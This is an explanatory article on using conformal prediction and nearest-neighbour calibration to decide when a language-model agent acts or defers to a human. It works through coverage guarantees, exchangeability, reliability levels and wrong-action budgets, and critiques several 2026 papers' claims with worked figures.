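# Conformal and nearest-neighbour calibration of confidence for language-model agents, and the assumptions behind its guarantees

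## What a guarantee about an agent's confidence says

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works out an answer and acts on it, for example by approving a refund or merging a change into a codebase. Some of its answers are wrong, so whoever runs the agent needs a rule for when it may act and when it should defer (hand the case to a human). Conformal prediction and nearest-neighbour calibration are two families of statistical methods for building such a rule from past runs with known outcomes, and both provide a mathematical guarantee about the rule. The guarantees sound similar but differ a lot in what they cover and in the assumptions they require.

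Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compare two poor options for an operator who has no rule for when an agent should defer. If the agent acts on everything, all its errors go through. If it sends everything to reviewers, it can do only as much as they have time to read. A confidence score with a threshold offers a middle course, in which the agent acts when the score is above the threshold and defers when it is below. The hard part is finding a score reliable enough to use this way.

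### The raw signals

Ideally the score would be *calibrated*: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same goes for every other value. Writing $c$ for the score and $Y=1$ for a right answer,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the score takes.}$$

It follows that a calibrated score must average out to the agent's overall accuracy, which makes for a quick check.

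The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to state a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents review finished patches for 100 software tasks and estimate the chance that each patch worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap also varies among newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave agents 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, whereas Claude Fable 5's accuracy on its high-confidence answers was within five points of its stated confidence. (The automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their wording,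 so the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably a bit smaller.) *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Five models did worse than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%. So an operator can't apply one standard discount to every model's stated confidence.

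Token probabilities are at least real probabilities, but they measure how likely a particular wording is, and the operator wants the probability that the answer is right. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability given the ones before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of that exact wording given the prompt. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer with different token probabilities.

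The signal is also sensitive to which tokens it is averaged over. To measure how well it ranks answers, Alves and Vermeersch used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The log-probability had an AUC of 0.80 when averaged over the tokens of the answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over everything the model wrote.

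Worse, a token-based signal can change meaning when the model is updated. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to forecast the success of its own runs. Before training, sharply peaked token probabilities were a better sign of success than the agent's stated confidence. After training, they weakly predicted failure in two of the three test environments, with AUCs of 0.40 and 0.43. In those environments, an operator who kept a threshold set on that signal before training would have favoured runs that were more likely to fail.

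Two confidence signals from one run can also be incompatible. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. If both were calibrated, each would average to the model's accuracy on those questions, so at least one was miscalibrated. Stated confidence certainly was, at 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

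Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and use the vote share of the most common answer as its confidence. This measures how consistently the model gives that answer, so a model with a settled misconception will repeat it in nearly every sample and get a vote share close to 100%. Lin and colleagues describe a further problem with actions. Two differently worded database queries may return the same result, so it isn't obvious which samples should count as agreeing.

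Votes among several models should help here, provided the models fail on different questions. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let three models from different developers debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. They average the models' probabilities for each option, then use the leading option's share and its margin over the runner-up. But Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to be right and wrong on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.43 under one way of scoring and 0.21 under another. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models, before any work began, whether the attempt would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, and 13% of those agreed forecasts were correct.

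Finally there are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They need access to the model's insides, which most commercial models don't offer. There does seem to be something to read: *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in the activations, almost at right angles to the direction that carries stated confidence. Alves and Vermeersch trained a probe on a model with two billion parameters and got an AUC of about 0.88, the best of all the methods they compared. Yet its scores missed the actual accuracy by 22 points on average. The model's stated confidence missed by only 7 points and ranked answers barely better than chance, taking just 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers. (This is one small model, and about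 98% of the answers come from a single reading-comprehension dataset.)

A score that gives every answer the agent's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an operator choose which answers to act on. For that, the score must also rank right answers above wrong ones. Comparing the score with outcomes can correct its numbers, but it doesn't fix a poor ranking. When Kaddour and colleagues refitted GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to actual outcomes, the average miss fell from 42 points to 1. The AUC before refitting was 0.58, and a rescaling that preserves the order can't raise it.

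### The calibration set and exchangeability

Comparing an agent's confidence with outcomes requires a *calibration set*, past queries on which someone has run the agent and marked its answers right or wrong. The methods in this field use it to set a threshold or a bound for new queries.

Any guarantee will be about answers *marked* right, and the marks may be wrong. After Sánchez let the grader accept equivalent spellings, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", 46 verdicts changed from wrong to right. A calibration set built on the original verdicts would have made the agents look worse than they were. This is at least the safer error, because a grader that is too lenient would produce a guarantee that overstates how often the agents are right.

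Past cases are evidence about a new case only if the new case resembles them in some way, and the standard assumption is *exchangeability*. The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same joint distribution, so the new case's position doesn't set it apart. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent (an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely), so exchangeability is the weaker requirement. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, identify it as the fundamental property that conformal prediction needs.

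The exchangeability assumption is fragile for agents because each step in a run depends on the steps before it, so step 3 and step 30 are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole debate as one case. Different queries must then be exchangeable, but the rounds inside a debate may depend on each other in any way. This is a sensible approach, but the assumption still fails if users start asking different things or if the developer updates the model, as in Hathidara's experiment.

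### Coverage on average and coverage case by case

Conformal prediction produces a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers that remain plausible, and doesn't directly give a probability that one answer is right. For a question with options A to D, the set might be {B}, {B, D}, or all four, and a large set means high uncertainty. Each candidate gets a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly it fits what the model produced. The prediction set keeps every candidate whose score is no higher than a threshold computed from the calibration set.

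The set *covers* a query if it contains the right answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the basic promise, *marginal coverage*, as

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new query, $Y_{n+1}$ is now its right answer, $\mathcal{C}$ is the prediction set and $\alpha$ is the error level that the user picks. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the promise is 90% coverage. The probability averages over the queries that might arrive and also over the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. Any particular operator has only one calibration set, and with bad luck in drawing it, coverage for that operator can fall somewhat below 90%.

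The average over queries hides much more. Suppose that 90% of queries are easy, with 95% coverage, and 10% are hard, with 45% coverage. Then overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90.$$

The 90% guarantee holds exactly over all 1,000 queries, since the sets miss the right answer on 100 of them. But 55 of those misses fall on the 100 hard queries, so for someone who sends only hard queries, the set misses the right answer more than half the time.

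*Conditional coverage* is the promise that this person probably thought they were getting. It requires

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for each query $x$, or, in a milder version, for each value of some feature such as difficulty. In the example it fails for the hard queries.

Ordinary calibration can hide the same problem in real agents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers in Sánchez's test a confidence of 90 or more. It was right on all 24 answers to questions with two linked look-ups, but on only 14 of 21 answers to questions designed to need five. If an operator replaced the stated 98% with the observed 83%, the figure would be correct on average, but too low for the short questions and far too high for the long ones. The samples are small, but the pattern matches the 95/45 example.

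### Counting actions

An operator mostly cares about what the agent does, which three rates describe. The *automation rate* is the share of all cases in which the agent acts. The *wrong-action rate* is the share of all cases in which it acts and is wrong. *Acted-on accuracy* is the share of the cases it acts on that it gets right. The first two rows below show results that Wang and colleagues report for their rule on two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, scaled to 1,000 cases each. The third row shows an agent that always defers.

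| Per 1,000 cases | Acts, right | Acts, wrong | Defers | Automation rate | Wrong-action rate | Acted-on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 814 | 30 | 156 | 84.4% | 3.0% | 96.4% |
| MuSR | 63 | 27 | 910 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 70.3% |
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

By wrong-action rate, MuSR looks slightly safer than BIG-Bench Hard. But on MuSR three actions in ten are mistakes. The rate is low because the agent hardly ever acts. (The MuSR figures average ten random splits of the data, and the rule acted in only two of them, so the 70.3% is shaky.)

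The three rates obey a simple identity:

$$\text{wrong-action rate} = \text{automation rate} \times (1 - \text{acted-on accuracy}).$$

Wang and colleagues list an automation rate of 32.3% on MuSR and a wrong-action rate of 32.8% for one of the comparison rules, which acts whenever confidence reaches 0.90. An agent can't act wrongly more often than it acts, so the second figure looks like the error rate over all cases, whether or not the agent acted. If so, it overstates how dangerous that rule is.

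A firm that pays for each mistake across its whole workload wants a low wrong-action rate, and may set a *wrong-action budget* $\beta$, the highest rate it will accept. A customer affected by an action instead wants high acted-on accuracy, which the budget may do little to ensure. If $\beta = 5\%$ and the agent acts on 10% of cases, half of its actions could be wrong without exceeding the budget.

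### How strong the promise is

One can set a threshold without a guarantee. Alves and Vermeersch choose a threshold on a validation sample, report the accuracy of the accepted answers, and state that they offer no finite-sample bound. A guarantee adds a claim about cases that nobody has marked yet, and such claims come in three strengths.

Marginal coverage is the weakest of these guarantees and requires the fewest assumptions. It is *distribution-free*, which means it holds for any distribution of queries, any model and any calibration set size, as long as the cases are exchangeable. It holds even for a terrible model, but the sets then grow until they cover often enough, and they may become too large to be useful. The guarantee is also only an average, which can hide problems like those in the 95/45 example.

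A stronger distribution-free guarantee provides 90% coverage within each group that the operator names in advance, such as hard queries, queries in Spanish, or refunds above some amount. This would fix the 95/45 example if someone can tell hard queries from easy ones before seeing how the agent did. Each group needs its own calibration cases, and the guarantee is still only an average within each group.

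What the operator would really like is a promise about the situation at hand. Local methods aim for that. They compress the run into a short numerical summary, the *state*, such as the leading answer's vote share and its margin, and ask for the *local correctness*

$$q(u) = \Pr(\text{the current answer is right} \mid \text{state} = u).$$

Few if any past runs will have exactly the state $u$, so a nearest-neighbour method uses the runs whose states were closest. Their success rate is informative about $q(u)$ only if the chance of being correct doesn't change too sharply between neighbours, which is an assumption about the data. Impossibility theorems show that without such an assumption, no method can give a useful guarantee at this level, however large the calibration set. Wang and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "conditional, not distribution-free". It requires a valid limit on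 the difference between neighbours, and a second limit on how much lower the chance of success could be given the run's full history than given the state alone.

Even under those assumptions, the local part of their result is a lower bound on correctness given the state, and it holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration data. Their theorem uses this bound to limit the wrong-action rate, which is again an average over all queries.

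## Split conformal calibration, from labelled runs to a threshold

*Split conformal prediction* is the usual way to get marginal coverage, which requires only exchangeability. It splits the data in two, using one part to build the nonconformity score and the other, the calibration set, to set the threshold. With a language model, most of the work of building the score is already done, because the developer has trained the model. The operator still has to choose the prompt, the sampling settings and the score formula before looking at the calibration set.

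Using the calibration data to choose a model can void the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who calibrates two models and keeps the one with smaller errors on that data. Either model's prediction sets have guaranteed coverage if the model is chosen before looking at the data, but not if it is chosen this way.

### The procedure and its proof

Given $n$ calibration cases and an error level $\alpha$, the procedure has three steps.

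1. For each calibration case, compute the nonconformity score of the *right* answer, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
3. For a new query, score every candidate answer and return all those with a score of at most $\hat q$.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With the same $\alpha$ and fewer than nine calibration cases, $k$ exceeds $n$, so there is no $k$th smallest score and the procedure must return every possible answer.

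The proof is short. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the right answer to the new query, which the operator doesn't know. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the scores are ranked together. The set covers the new query exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$, and this happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of the $n+1$ scores. Therefore

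$$\Pr(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad 1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the example, coverage is exactly 90/100. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. Step 2 uses $n+1$ because the new case also takes a place in the ranking.

If scores can be equal, coverage is still at least $1-\alpha$, but it can exceed the upper limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the limit must be raised by the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. This hardly matters for scores that rarely repeat, such as distances or probabilities, but it matters a lot for scores that take only a few values, as some of the results below show.

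### How much one calibration set can mislead

To see how far coverage can stray from 90% with a single calibration set, assume that the cases are independent draws from one source and that the scores don't tie. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a new right answer scores at most $t$. Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage on future queries is $F(\hat q)$. The values $F(S_1), \dots, F(S_n)$ behave like $n$ independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $F(\hat q)$ is the $k$-th smallest of them. This has a known distribution:

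$$F(\hat q) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) dates the result to 2012 and attributes it to Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction.

For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ the distribution is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{101}} \approx 0.030,$$

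or three percentage points. At $n = 999$ it falls to about one point. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) puts it, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and the lower tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set turns up. With 99 cases, about 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.

An operator can guard against an unlucky calibration sample by choosing a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to pick one so that coverage falls below the target with probability at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. With 99 cases and $\delta = 5\%$, this means taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The chance of coverage below 90% then drops from 46% to about 2.5% (the 94th would leave it at 6%). The prediction sets become larger, and average coverage rises to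 95%. This stronger guarantee also requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that the distribution of calibration scores converges to the true one.

### Scores for language models

On a multiple-choice question, an operator who can see the model's probability for each option can score an option as one minus its probability. Suppose the model gives A 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.07 and D 0.03. If this is a calibration case and B is correct, the case contributes a score of 0.80. If it's a new query and the threshold is 0.85, the prediction set is {A, B}, the options with a probability of at least 0.15. A common alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the one being scored, which gives B a score of 0.90.

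Many commercial models return only text, so Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, builds a score from repeated samples. The operator asks the same question $K$ times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by size. An answer's score is its group's rank. If ten samples of a maths problem give 42 seven times, 44 twice and 40 once, the right answer, 44, has a score of 2. The prediction set for a new query contains the top $M$ groups, where $M$ is the threshold from the calibration set.

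The coverage proof compares one score per question, so the samples for a question don't have to be independent of each other. The operator can stop sampling early when one answer is clearly ahead, as long as the stopping rule depends only on the query and the samples, not on the correct answer. Mouzouni's stopping rule used about half of the 20 samples allowed per question, with almost no change in coverage.

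The grouping rule affects the size of the sets. When Mouzouni ranked the raw text of answers without grouping them, GPT-4.1's average set on a film-recommendation benchmark grew from 1.10 to 1.81 answers.

Rank is a crude score, though, because nearly all calibration cases have rank 1 or 2. With so many ties, the upper limit on coverage no longer applies. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right about 95% of the time. With a 90% target, the threshold was 1 and coverage averaged 95.1% over 100 random splits of the data. That is about five points above the target, while $1/(n+1)$ would allow only 0.2 points with 500 calibration cases. Mouzouni nonetheless claims in the abstract that correctness is within $1/(n+1)$ of the target. The upper limit in the theorem behind this claim comes from an earlier result that assumes no ties.

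Vote shares from the same samples can stand in for option probabilities. Mouzouni compared the options on GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of three OpenAI models in the test, using GSM8K and a 90% target:

| Score | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the answer | 96.0% | 1.35 |
| One minus vote share | 92.4% | 1.02 |
| Running total of vote shares | 89.4% | 1.61 |

Mouzouni recommends rank as a default because of its safety margin. On these figures one minus vote share looks better, since it meets the target with sets that are a quarter smaller. (The 89.4% doesn't contradict the theory, since a single split can land slightly below the target.)

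A valid score can also be nearly useless. *TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025) scores each sampled answer by its total token entropy, which sums the model's uncertainty at each token. At a 90% target, its prediction sets contained close to nine of the ten samples on average. Sets that large mostly show that the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The reliability level

An operator usually wants the agent to act on one answer, so Mouzouni looks for the highest coverage level at which the calibrated set contains only the most common answer.

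This is easy to work out. Let $m$ be the number of calibration cases in which the most common answer is right, so that $m$ scores equal 1. The threshold is 1 exactly when the $k$-th smallest score is 1, that is, when $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil \le m$. The largest level $1-\alpha$ that satisfies this is

$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{m}{n+1}.$$

So the reliability level is the accuracy of the most common answer on the calibration set, with $n+1$ instead of $n$ in the denominator. For each question, a person only has to mark the most common answer right or wrong, and Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 of these checks are enough.

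The main experiments drew ten samples per question and used up to 500 calibration questions per benchmark. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on GSM8K and 83.4% on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 academic subjects. GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8% and 66.5%. Of the two models with public weights, Llama 4 Maverick reached 95.4% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MMLU, and Mistral Small reached 93.8% and 77.8%. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, but the method would work the same way on newer models.

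Mouzouni also writes that, within each model family, less capable models have lower levels. But in the same results GPT-4.1-mini, the middle model of the three, scored 96.0% on GSM8K, above the larger GPT-4.1. The difference is seven questions out of 500, so it's probably noise, and a gap that small is weak evidence for ranking one model above another.

Repeated sampling itself contributed little. In theory, if each sample is right with probability $p > 1/2$, the chance that the most common answer among $K$ samples is wrong is at most $e^{-2K(p-1/2)^2}$, which shrinks quickly as $K$ grows. But for $p = 0.7$ and $K = 10$ this bound is still 45%, and more samples don't help when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Going from one sample to 20 cut GPT-4.1's error rate on GSM8K from 6.4% to 4.6%, but on MMLU only from 21.2% to 20.0%.

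The level means something different on two of the five benchmarks, where samples are grouped by whether they are right. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Mouzouni runs each sampled program against the tests and groups the programs into "pass" and "fail". For TruthfulQA, which asks open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 judges each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The most common "answer" is therefore right when most samples are right. An operator without tests or a judge couldn't form these groups for a new query, so the level for these benchmarks describes the model's typical sample more than a usable voting rule.

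### Questions where no sample is right

A right answer that never appears among the samples has no rank, so Mouzouni gives it an infinite score. If more than roughly $\alpha$ of the calibration set has infinite scores, the threshold is infinite too. The coverage proof still holds, but only for a set containing every possible answer, including those the model never produced, and nobody can list such a set for an open-ended question. Mouzouni returns only the answers that appeared in the samples, so the returned set omits the right answer whenever no sample was right.

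GPT-4.1's sets missed their 90% target on three of the five benchmarks for this reason. They covered 83.8% of questions on MMLU, 79.2% on the film-recommendation benchmark and 70.7% on HumanEval. The model gave no right answer in 20 samples on 15.2%, 20.8% and 26.8% of the questions respectively, which accounts for nearly all the misses. One of Mouzouni's theorems states that coverage is guaranteed for any agent, even one that is never right. This is true for the set of every possible answer but not for the sets in the experiments, as Mouzouni acknowledges in a later remark.

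Mouzouni argues that the calibration itself is sound, because coverage was above 96% among the questions with at least one right sample. This is weak evidence on HumanEval, which has only two groups, pass and fail. The threshold was 2, so the set contained the passing group whenever any of the ten samples for a question passed. Coverage on these questions would have been high almost whatever the calibration scores were. On MMLU, the paper reports GPT-4.1's coverage as 83.8% in the main results but about 98% in two other comparisons with the same target. The higher figures would make sense if they leave out the questions with no right sample.

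Xu and Lu discard every question for which no sample matches the reference answer, and only then split the rest into calibration and test questions. The remaining questions may well be exchangeable with each other, but the coverage figures apply only to questions that the model gets right at least once, and an operator can't tell whether a new query is one of those. By contrast, Vellore and Jha (2026), who apply conformal prediction to small text classifiers in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, never filter the calibration set by whether the model was correct, on the grounds that doing so breaks exchangeability and invalidates the guarantee.

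The reliability level avoids the problem because a question with no correct sample counts as a miss, like any other question whose most common answer is wrong.

### Whether the reliability level is a lower bound

The theorem that coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ applies to an $\alpha$ that the user fixes in advance. Mouzouni cites it in stating that the reliability level is a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right in future. But the reliability level depends on the calibration scores, so a lucky calibration set raises it without making the agent more accurate.

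The claim does hold on average. If the most common answer is right with probability $p$, the expected value of $m$ is $np$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m}{n+1}\right] = \frac{n}{n+1}\,p = p - \frac{p}{n+1}.$$

The average level is slightly below the true accuracy, and the gap is at most $1/(n+1)$. A single calibration set is another matter. Take $n = 100$ independent cases and a true accuracy of 90%. The level $m/101$ exceeds 90% whenever $m$ is 91 or more, and the binomial distribution gives

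$$\Pr(m \ge 91) = \sum_{j=91}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.9^{\,j}\, 0.1^{\,100-j} \approx 0.45.$$

So the "lower bound" is too high in about 45% of calibration draws. More data doesn't make this rarer. With 1,000 cases, it is too high in about 48% of draws, though by a smaller amount.

The standard remedy is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Given $m$ right answers out of $n$, it is the accuracy $L$ at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

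$$\sum_{j=m}^{n} \binom{n}{j} L^{\,j} (1-L)^{\,n-j} = 0.05.$$

If the true accuracy is below $L$, the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one was less than 5%. The bound therefore exceeds the true accuracy in at most 5% of calibration draws, whatever that accuracy is. For 90 right answers out of 100, the reliability level is 89.1% and the exact bound is 83.6%.

One can recover $m$ from each level that Mouzouni reports and calculate the bound. For GPT-4.1 this gives:

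| Benchmark | Right in calibration | Reliability level | Accuracy on test questions | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 396 of 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 474 of 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% | 93% |
| MMLU | 418 of 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% | 81% |
| Film recommendation | 95 of 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% | 69% |
| HumanEval | 58 of 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% | 61% |

The reliability level is higher than test accuracy by four points on MMLU and five on HumanEval. These gaps don't prove that the level is too high, because test accuracy is itself an estimate from a limited number of questions, but exceeding it on two of the five benchmarks is about what you'd expect from a number that is too high almost half the time. The exact bound is also above test accuracy on MMLU, but only by about a point, which is well within the noise.

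The difference matters most when an operator uses the number to decide whether to deploy an agent, as Mouzouni intends. An agent can meet a 90% requirement on the reliability level with up to 9 wrong answers in 100 calibration questions, or 4 in 50, but the exact bound allows at most 4 in 100, or 1 in 50. An operator who makes 50 quick checks can therefore certify 90% accuracy only for an agent that is almost never wrong.

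Comparing several models on the gate makes the problem worse. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 90%, and their results on 100 calibration questions are independent. There is about a 95% chance that at least one has a reliability level above 90%, so an operator who picks the highest level will nearly always pick an overstatement. Even the guarantee on average no longer holds, because it applied to each model separately and not to the one with the highest level. The operator can correct the exact bound by using 1% instead of 5% for each of the five models. The chance that any of the five bounds is too high is then at most 5%, even if the models tend to fail on the same questions.

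## Turning calibration into a rule for acting or deferring

A prediction set shows which answers remain plausible, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do. For a refund request, the set {approve, reject} is certain to contain the right answer but doesn't help the agent choose between them.

### Acting when the set holds one answer

The usual rule is to act when the prediction set contains exactly one answer and to defer when it contains several. The human reviewer then gets a shortlist, which is more useful than a refusal alone. The agent also defers if the set is empty, which happens when no candidate fits well enough.

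It's tempting to think that with 90% coverage, 90% of the single-answer sets are right. This doesn't follow. Suppose that out of 1,000 queries, 400 get a single answer and 600 get a larger set. If 580 of the larger sets contain the right answer, then 90% coverage needs only 320 of the single answers to be right:

$$\frac{580 + 320}{1000} = 90\%, \qquad \frac{320}{400} = 80\%.$$

Larger sets have more chances to include the right answer, so they can raise the average coverage. But the agent acts only when a set contains only one answer.

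Coverage does limit the wrong-action rate. Whenever the agent acts on a wrong answer, the set has missed the right one, so

$$\Pr(\text{acts and is wrong}) \le \Pr(\text{set misses the right answer}) \le \alpha.$$

The share of actions that are wrong is at most $\alpha$ divided by the automation rate. In the example, this limit is 10% / 40% = 25%. If the agent acts on 10% of cases or fewer, the guarantee allows all its actions to be wrong.

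### The rule applied to a debate among three models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested the single-answer rule on debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models debated 8,312 questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects over four rounds. In each round, every model received a summary of the others' previous answers and gave a probability for each option. An option's nonconformity score is one minus the average of the three models' probabilities for it. The researchers used half of the questions for calibration and set a separate threshold for each subject and round.

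Pooling before calibrating means no single model has to be well calibrated. With a 95% target, coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across subjects and rounds, about as expected for calibration sets of this size.

The next table shows what the single-answer rule would do after the last round in four of the subjects. The counts follow from the paper's percentages for unanimous answers, because at these thresholds a set can contain exactly one answer only if all three models favour it.

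| Subject | Coverage | Single-answer sets | Wrong | Share of actions wrong | Wrong-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 96.4% | 18 of 551 | 4 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Health | 95.6% | 111 of 409 | 8 | 7% | 2.0% |
| Economics | 93.6% | 285 of 422 | 19 | 7% | 4.5% |
| Physics | 94.2% | 539 of 650 | 17 | 3% | 2.6% |

Law has the highest coverage and the lowest wrong-action rate, but also the highest error rate when the agent acts. That rate, 22%, is imprecise because it comes from only eighteen cases, but the guarantee would permit it. The law threshold keeps every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.3%, so the agent can act only when the other nine options all fall below that level, and even in those cases the models were sometimes wrong.

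Debate can produce this kind of confident error. The three models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 469 of those debates ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, the total was 586. An agent that acts whenever the models agree would act on all 586 wrong answers.

The single-answer rule holds back 480 of these. But simpler rules do nearly as well, as *From Debate to Decision* acknowledges. One acts when the top pooled probability is at least 0.95, without using any calibration data. The others tune a cutoff on the top probability, or on the entropy (spread) of the pooled probabilities, aiming for 95% acted-on accuracy in calibration. The counts below cover only the unanimous answers:

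| Rule | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers acted on | Share of actions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unanimous answer | 586 | 3,434 | 14.6% |
| Single-answer set | 106 | 2,337 | 4.3% |
| Top probability at least 0.95 | 121 | 2,514 | 4.6% |
| Tuned top probability | 119 | 2,284 | 5.0% |
| Tuned entropy | 117 | 2,229 | 5.0% |

So the conformal step doesn't clearly lead to better decisions here than a round-number threshold would, though it adds the guarantee and the shortlist. The abstract of the workshop version of *From Debate to Decision* presents the result more favourably, comparing the intercepted errors with only 2 new wrong single answers, a ratio of 240 to 1. That ratio leaves out the 106 unanimous wrong answers that still got through. With those included, the agent would act wrongly on 108 of 4,158 questions, or 2.6%, which is within the 5% that coverage allows.

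The method can also stop a debate at the first round that yields a single answer. This saves model calls, but it gives the agent four chances to act on a wrong answer, and the coverage guarantee applies only to a round the operator fixes in advance. *From Debate to Decision* therefore makes no coverage claim for early stopping. It reports 90.0% to 96.8% accuracy on single answers reached before the last round, up to 22 points better than acting on agreement, and attributes the gain to refusing hard questions rather than to better reasoning.

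A crude way to restore the guarantee would be to calibrate each round at an error level of 1.25%, so that the four chances of error add up to at most 5%. The paper's results at a 1% level suggest that the agent would then act much less often. With early stopping, it acted on about 63% of questions at the 5% level, but on only about 22% at the 1% level, including none of the law questions. At such a strict level, the few calibration questions on which the models were confidently wrong determine the threshold, which becomes so lenient that the sets include nearly every option.

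### Conformal risk control

If an operator cares about wrong actions, calibrating the action itself is more direct. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Suppose the agent acts when its confidence is above a threshold $\lambda$. For calibration case $i$, let the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the agent would act at that threshold and be wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only turn actions into deferrals, so this loss never rises with $\lambda$.

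Given a wrong-action budget $\beta$, the operator chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \beta.$$

With 500 calibration cases and 12 wrong actions at some threshold, the left side is 13/501, or about 2.6%. A 3% budget would allow this threshold, but a 2.5% budget would require a stricter one, with at most 11 wrong actions.

The extra 1 counts the new case as a wrong action. Suppose the new case's loss were also known, and let $\lambda^*$ be the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\beta$. The operator assumes the worst about the new case, so the operator's threshold is at least as strict as $\lambda^*$. A stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the new case's loss is no higher than it would be at $\lambda^*$. Because $\lambda^*$ depends on all $n+1$ cases in the same way, exchangeability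 implies that the new case's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the expected average loss over all of them, which is at most $\beta$.

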